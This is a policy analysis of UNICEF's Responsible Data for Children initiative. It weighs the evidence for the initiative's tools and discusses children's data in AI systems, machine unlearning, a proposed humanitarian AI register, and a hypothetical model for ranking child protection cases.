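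Training reached people who were more likely to act on it. Ragnet describes a two-hour session for UNICEF staff from different parts of the world, at which Mac Glovinsky of the Learning Passport said RD4C had helped advance his work. At a 75-minute webinar in March 2022, The GovLab and UNICEF introduced all five tools to UNICEF staff, partners and academics, and Alessandra Fassio explained how the Data for Children Collaborative used them. Sessions like these can make people aware of the tools, but they do little for the frontline workers who need training most, because most of those workers are employed by governments and charities and the sessions were not aimed at them.

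A service for users of Primero, case-management software for child protection, looks more promising. *Data Governance That Puts Children First* describes help with data governance that Primero includes in its subscription. Specialists choose from the Diagnostic, Decision Provenance Mapping and the 22 Questions to suit the customer, and may add workshops or fact-finding. Customers can get this help while they are setting up a system, when it is still easy to change who can see a record. Unlike a downloaded tool, the service also provides someone responsible for finishing the exercise. Primero promises savings from avoided data breaches but doesn't say how much, or how many customers have used the service.

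UNICEF's wider programme, DG4C, also has local projects. UNICEF names Guatemala, Uganda, Albania, China and Abu Dhabi as locations, but this list does not show what changed there.

### Have the tools changed anything?

The most specific evidence comes from the Data for Children Collaborative, which reports that its assessment changed several projects. A team working on HIV saw that it should limit access to its final product and questioned whether to share it publicly. Researchers on child poverty reconsidered wording that might encourage negative assumptions about why families do not use services. They also decided against maps or images that could identify a household. The Collaborative writes that the researchers shared only "disaggregated" information, but it must mean aggregated. *Code of Ethics* adds that the assessment shaped the design and release of the data in UNICEF's Climate Risk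 Index.

These are concrete decisions of the kind a good ethics review should produce. The Collaborative also admits that some teams saw the assessment as one more form to complete, which makes the rest of its account easier to believe. But the Collaborative is judging its own tool, and careful researchers might have made the same choices without it. When it published these results, it was only planning to use the mid-project and final questions on its live projects.

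The Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Data for Children Collaborative with UNICEF* describes independent research at the University of Edinburgh that uses the Collaborative as a test bed to help evaluate and refine its assessment. However, Edinburgh is one of the Collaborative's partners, and the researchers are not ideally placed to judge a method they are helping to improve.

Aurora's results come from a programme that brought social and health services to poor families. *Social inclusion using digital tools in Romania*, by one of the programme's funders, Fondation Botnar, reports positive developments for children in 45 communities in Bacău. UNICEF also cites an evaluation of the same work. Improvements in those children's lives cannot be evidence that RD4C's principles or tools work, because Aurora's software dates from 2014, four years before RD4C began.

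None of this evidence comes from comparing organisations that used a tool with similar ones that did not, or the same system before and after a tool was used. UNICEF and The GovLab could start by revisiting their own case studies. For example, they could ask Childline whether its software now logs who opens a child's record and, if so, whether RD4C contributed to the change.

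## Children's data in AI systems

Aurora's app was already making inferences about families when the RD4C team visited Romania. In the 2019 report, Young and colleagues accepted that algorithms can speed up decisions, but warned that biased inferences can hurt people who need medical care or a job. They thought the danger was greater for children, who often lack the means to contest a decision or correct the data behind it. They cited a tutorial from a 2016 data-mining conference for this, but gave no case involving a child.

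The Responsible Data for Children initiative advises organisations to scrutinise inferred data before using it. An inference drawn from a child's behaviour or from metadata, such as the time and place of a phone call, can reveal the child's family situation. Organisations that feed such inferences into automated tools should be able to explain them, provide oversight and check for bias. They should also make sure nobody can identify the children by analysing the data without permission. A model's score or prediction is also an inference, so this advice applies to AI almost unchanged. It does not specify how much explanation is enough.

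### The 2023 argument about aid and AI

In December 2023, Roxana Radu, an associate professor at Oxford, and Eugenia Olliaro, who leads RD4C at UNICEF, published an article about machine learning on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The article mentions RD4C only in describing Olliaro's job and does not use the seven principles, so it reflects the views of one of the initiative's leaders, not an agreed RD4C position.

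The argument starts with the purpose for which data is collected. A family gives an aid agency its details to get food or shelter. The agency is under pressure to share data quickly, and the details may end up in an AI system unrelated to the family's request. These systems are so complex and opaque that it is hard to check whether later versions or related products still use what a model learned from the data. Many agencies lack the money and expertise to build their own tools, so they work with technology companies, which have a commercial reason to include as much data as possible.

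Removing names does not end the risk. A table that counts children above a certain age by sex could help someone who wants to keep girls out of secondary school. This would take only a spreadsheet, so the example is about group data rather than AI. But AI makes the mosaic effect more likely, because many such tables become easier to combine.

The Red Cross's doubts about consent in emergencies also apply to AI, because people who refuse may get no aid. Radu and Olliaro add that people may agree without understanding what an AI system could do with their information.

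The weakest part of the argument is the claim that data move from relief work into commercial products. Radu and Olliaro give no example of this and concede that "we know very little about the harms" from AI in humanitarian work. The risk is still plausible, but an agency's files reach a model only if somebody uploads them or signs a contract that lets the supplier train on them. A contract clause forbidding such training would be the cheapest safeguard available.

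### What the three recommendations would take

Radu and Olliaro first recommend that agencies and their partners be open about which data relating to children, personal or not, go into models, and that they assess the long-term consequences. This is their most practical recommendation, because an agency can start with a list of its own systems. It would have to word the public version of that list carefully, because the fact that a model holds records of unaccompanied children in a named camp would itself be sensitive group data.

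They also ask organisations to specify how AI systems are designed, and in particular how they "unlearn" in situations of high vulnerability. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Erasing a child's record from a database after training does not do this, because it leaves the model's internal numbers, called weights, unchanged. Training sets these weights through many small adjustments as the software works through examples. Each record slightly shifts many weights, and the same weights also reflect all the other records.

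The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the record. Engineers can reduce the work by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Retraining a model built on a few thousand case files may take minutes, but retraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so researchers have developed approximate methods that adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

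Approximate methods can stop a model from repeating a text, but the information often survives in the weights. Researchers have recovered supposedly removed material by briefly training a model on related text. Success is also hard to prove, because the proper comparison is with a model retrained without the data, and these methods are meant to avoid that retraining.

Children's data raise two more difficulties. An agency can ask for the removal only of records it knows are in the model, so the training data must be disclosed first. Removing one girl's record also does not remove what the model learned from thousands of similar ones. The model could still reveal, for example, that households without adults cluster near a certain water point. Agencies would do better to keep sensitive records out of large models and to treat unlearning as a way of limiting the damage from mistakes.

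Finally, Radu and Olliaro recommend a public register of AI systems tested and vetted for humanitarian use. It would set minimum standards for children's data, help agencies learn from one another before a crisis, and let the public examine the systems during and after one. Radu and Olliaro don't say who would run the register, who would pay for the tests, or how a system would be removed.

The Netherlands and the United Kingdom publish registers of algorithms used by public bodies, which offer a partial model for a humanitarian register. The public bodies write the entries themselves, so an entry shows that a system exists but does not establish that it is safe. Outside testers would need to check the systems in a humanitarian register before they could be called "vetted".

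### AI in the partners' later work

The GovLab has published a lot on AI since then, mostly in programmes other than RD4C. *Paving the Path* (Chafetz, Marcucci and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2024 the GovLab worked with Microsoft on how generative AI and open data could support each other, and updated a collection of local governments' AI policies. The GovLab also produced a learning package on responsible data for refugee children, for UNICEF and UNHCR (the UN refugee agency) offices, but *Paving the Path* doesn't mention AI in its summary of the package.

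*Reimagining Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zahuranec, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses the consent problem more directly than the previous year's work. It describes a report on "social licensing", written with the French Development Agency. An organisation establishes what a community wants, documents the conditions for re-using its data and identifies ways to enforce them, rather than relying on individual consent alone. An aid agency could do this before an emergency, when families can refuse without losing food aid. The report calls for real-world pilots and better oversight, so the method is still at an early stage.

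The GovLab also consulted young people about the re-use of data on health and wellbeing. With support from UNICEF and a Lancet commission on adolescent health, it ran remote workshops with more than 120 participants from around the world. Remote workshops are cheap and reach many countries, but they are likely to miss the children Radu and Olliaro worry about most, who may have no internet connection.

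RD4C itself seems to have produced less on AI. The Living Library lists new features of the initiative's relaunched website, and none is specific to AI. AI is one of DG4C's three areas. UNICEF says the programme's engagement with young people ensures that AI reflects children's rights and preferences, but sets no separate test for AI there.

In the Commitment, UNICEF also promised to work with a technology company to build a prototype that would put young people's preferences into a "specialised model" for use in the chosen settings and similar ones. The young people's remarks would then become data in an AI system, so the project would be a good place to test the 2023 recommendations. PARIS21 doesn't mention the prototype among the first year's results, but does list the launch of a Beneficial AI for Children Coalition at the AI Action Summit in February 2025.

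### An illustration: ranking child protection cases

Hanan describes a child protection case "routed by a system no one fully understands". For example, suppose a district office receives more reports of abuse and neglect than its social workers can follow up in a week. A company offers a model trained on ten years of the office's case files. The model gives each new report an urgency score based on the child's age, earlier reports and school absences, and staff start with the highest-scoring reports.

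| RD4C principle | What the office can do | Where the principle strains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose-Driven | State the goal, such as faster visits to children in serious danger | Staff opened the old files to help the children in them, and the model uses them to sort other children |
| People-Centric | Treat every score as inferred data and check it before acting | Children whom services rarely reach have thin files and may score too low |
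| Participatory | Ask caregivers and adults who grew up in care what should count as urgent | A child in danger may not be able to discuss her score safely |
| Protective of Children's Rights | Protect the scores as strictly as the case files | A high score can label a family even if the report proves false |
| Proportional | Leave out details that do not improve the ranking | Deleting a file does not remove its influence on the model |
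| Professionally Accountable | Record who chose the model, approved it and can overrule it | Nobody may be able to say why one child ranked above another |
| Prevention of Harms | Try the model alongside staff before relying on it | Its accuracy may fall later as laws or reporting habits change |

Most of the middle column is ordinary good practice, and the office could start on it immediately. The training data need more thought. If the model is trained on the cases that staff marked as urgent, it will learn their mistakes too. Hanan warns that marginalised children are especially likely to be missing from administrative data, and that models trained on such data build the exclusion into the system. The office should regularly visit a random sample of low-scoring cases, because otherwise it won't find out which children the model misses.

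**Re-use.** A year later, the company wants to sell the model to a neighbouring district, and the welfare office wants to use the scores to look for benefit fraud. The RD4C re-use rule covers data, and the company could argue that a trained model contains no case files. Accepting this argument would defeat the rule, since the model's value comes from the files. The contract should require the office's approval for each new use of the model, just as for the files. The fraud request should be refused in any case, because looking for fraud is inconsistent with the reason the office collected the families' details.

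This model is small enough to retrain every year without the files whose retention period has ended. But if a child comes to harm after getting a low score, investigators will need the version that produced the score, which was trained on files that have since been deleted. The principles call for both deletion and accountability but don't specify which takes priority. A reasonable compromise is to store old versions securely for a fixed period and allow access only for an inquiry.

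Young and colleagues cite a 2019 computing paper by Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Chris Norval for the idea of decision provenance. RD4C asks for the reasons behind each decision, but a model has no reasons in that sense to record. The office can log the model's version, the inputs, the score and what the social worker did next. That log shows what happened, but not why a boy with two earlier reports scored 34 and his neighbour scored 80. A simple points system, in which any social worker can add up the factors, would be a better choice even if it ranked cases slightly less accurately.

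Hanan suggests that governments ask whether they can change or drop any such model without disrupting services for children, and whether people can explain, audit and challenge decisions that affect them. If the company can't satisfy the office on these points, the office should not buy the model. Even with a good model, a social worker should read every report, and the score should determine only the reading order.

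### UNICEF's wider work on AI

Much of UNICEF's AI policy comes from outside RD4C. UNICEF Innocenti released the third version of its guidance on AI and children in December 2025. It sets ten requirements for governments and companies, according to XUNICEF News and Views' *Guidance on AI and Children* (2025). Its requirements on privacy, non-discrimination, transparency and accountability overlap with RD4C. Others, such as supporting children's wellbeing and teaching them skills for AI, go well beyond handling data.

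UNICEF has an AI strategy for its own work from 2025 to 2030. Its principles include necessity and proportionality, data protection and the inclusion of children, all of which also appear in RD4C. The strategy also makes human oversight a separate principle, whereas RD4C mentions oversight of automated tools only within a single practice. This is an improvement, because a score can be wrong about a child even if it is lawful, proportionate and well protected.

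UNICEF already works on AI in the sort of programmes RD4C covers. Its *Backing those building responsible AI with and for children* (2026) mentions software that looks for anomalies in humanitarian cash transfers and diagnostic tools for community health workers. A false alarm could delay a family's money, so the cash-transfer software is a good candidate for Decision Provenance Mapping. UNICEF doesn't say there whether anyone has applied RD4C's tools to these systems.

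Children also use AI themselves. UNICEF's *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (June 2026) estimated that at least 20 million children in ten countries had used it. About 13 million used it for learning and homework, and more than 2 million, or one in ten, asked it for advice about their worries.

The estimates come from household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, and a similar number of parents or caregivers. The countries include Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and Montenegro. Researchers scaled the answers up using population figures and rates of internet use. The 20 million therefore covers only these countries and excludes children under 12. The "adults" in the title are only the surveyed parents and caregivers. These limits mostly make the total too low, and children's use of AI is clearly widespread.

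UNICEF used the figures to support five requests to governments and companies on research, law, safe design, AI literacy and internet access. The requests do not include unlearning or a register of humanitarian systems. A week later, in Geneva, UNICEF launched a coalition on children's rights and AI with the governments of France and Spain (UNICEF, *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

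UNICEF's newest line of work could help with the testing that a register would need. In September 2026, it co-hosted the New York event that launched the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, according to *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026). Henrietta Ridley, who heads AI at UNICEF, said that children's experience of AI varies with age, language, culture and circumstances, so a test has to account for those differences. Lily Caprani, UNICEF's advocacy chief, wanted evaluators to ask whether children are learning and flourishing as well as whether they are safe. An evaluation of the case-ranking model would also have to look beyond children's use of AI, because the children this model affects never use it.

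### Harms that data rules do not reach

In *Beyond algorithms*, Vosloo and Aptel (2025) discuss AI companions, apps designed to form bonds with their users, and call for urgent action on sexual exchanges between chatbots and children. UNICEF's *Responsible AI for Children and Young People* lists emotional dependency on companion chatbots as a new risk. An app that collects very little data and deletes conversations daily could fully satisfy RD4C's principles on data handling and still leave a child dependent on it.

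The initiative's principles would help where a chatbot company keeps children's conversations. A log of a child's worries is highly sensitive, and a guess about her mood is inferred data. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* (2026) says companies must never use children's data to increase engagement at the expense of their wellbeing. Such a rule would make it harder to tailor an app to a child's weak moments, but it would not change a chatbot that flatters every user in the same way. That is a matter for product design, testing with children and safety law.

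A quarter of the children in UNICEF's ten-country survey feared sexual deepfakes, which are also only partly a data problem. A school can avoid publishing pupils' photographs, and RD4C gives it good reasons to ask whether it needs to publish them. But voluntary principles won't stop a classmate who takes a picture from a girl's own social media account, where no data steward is involved.
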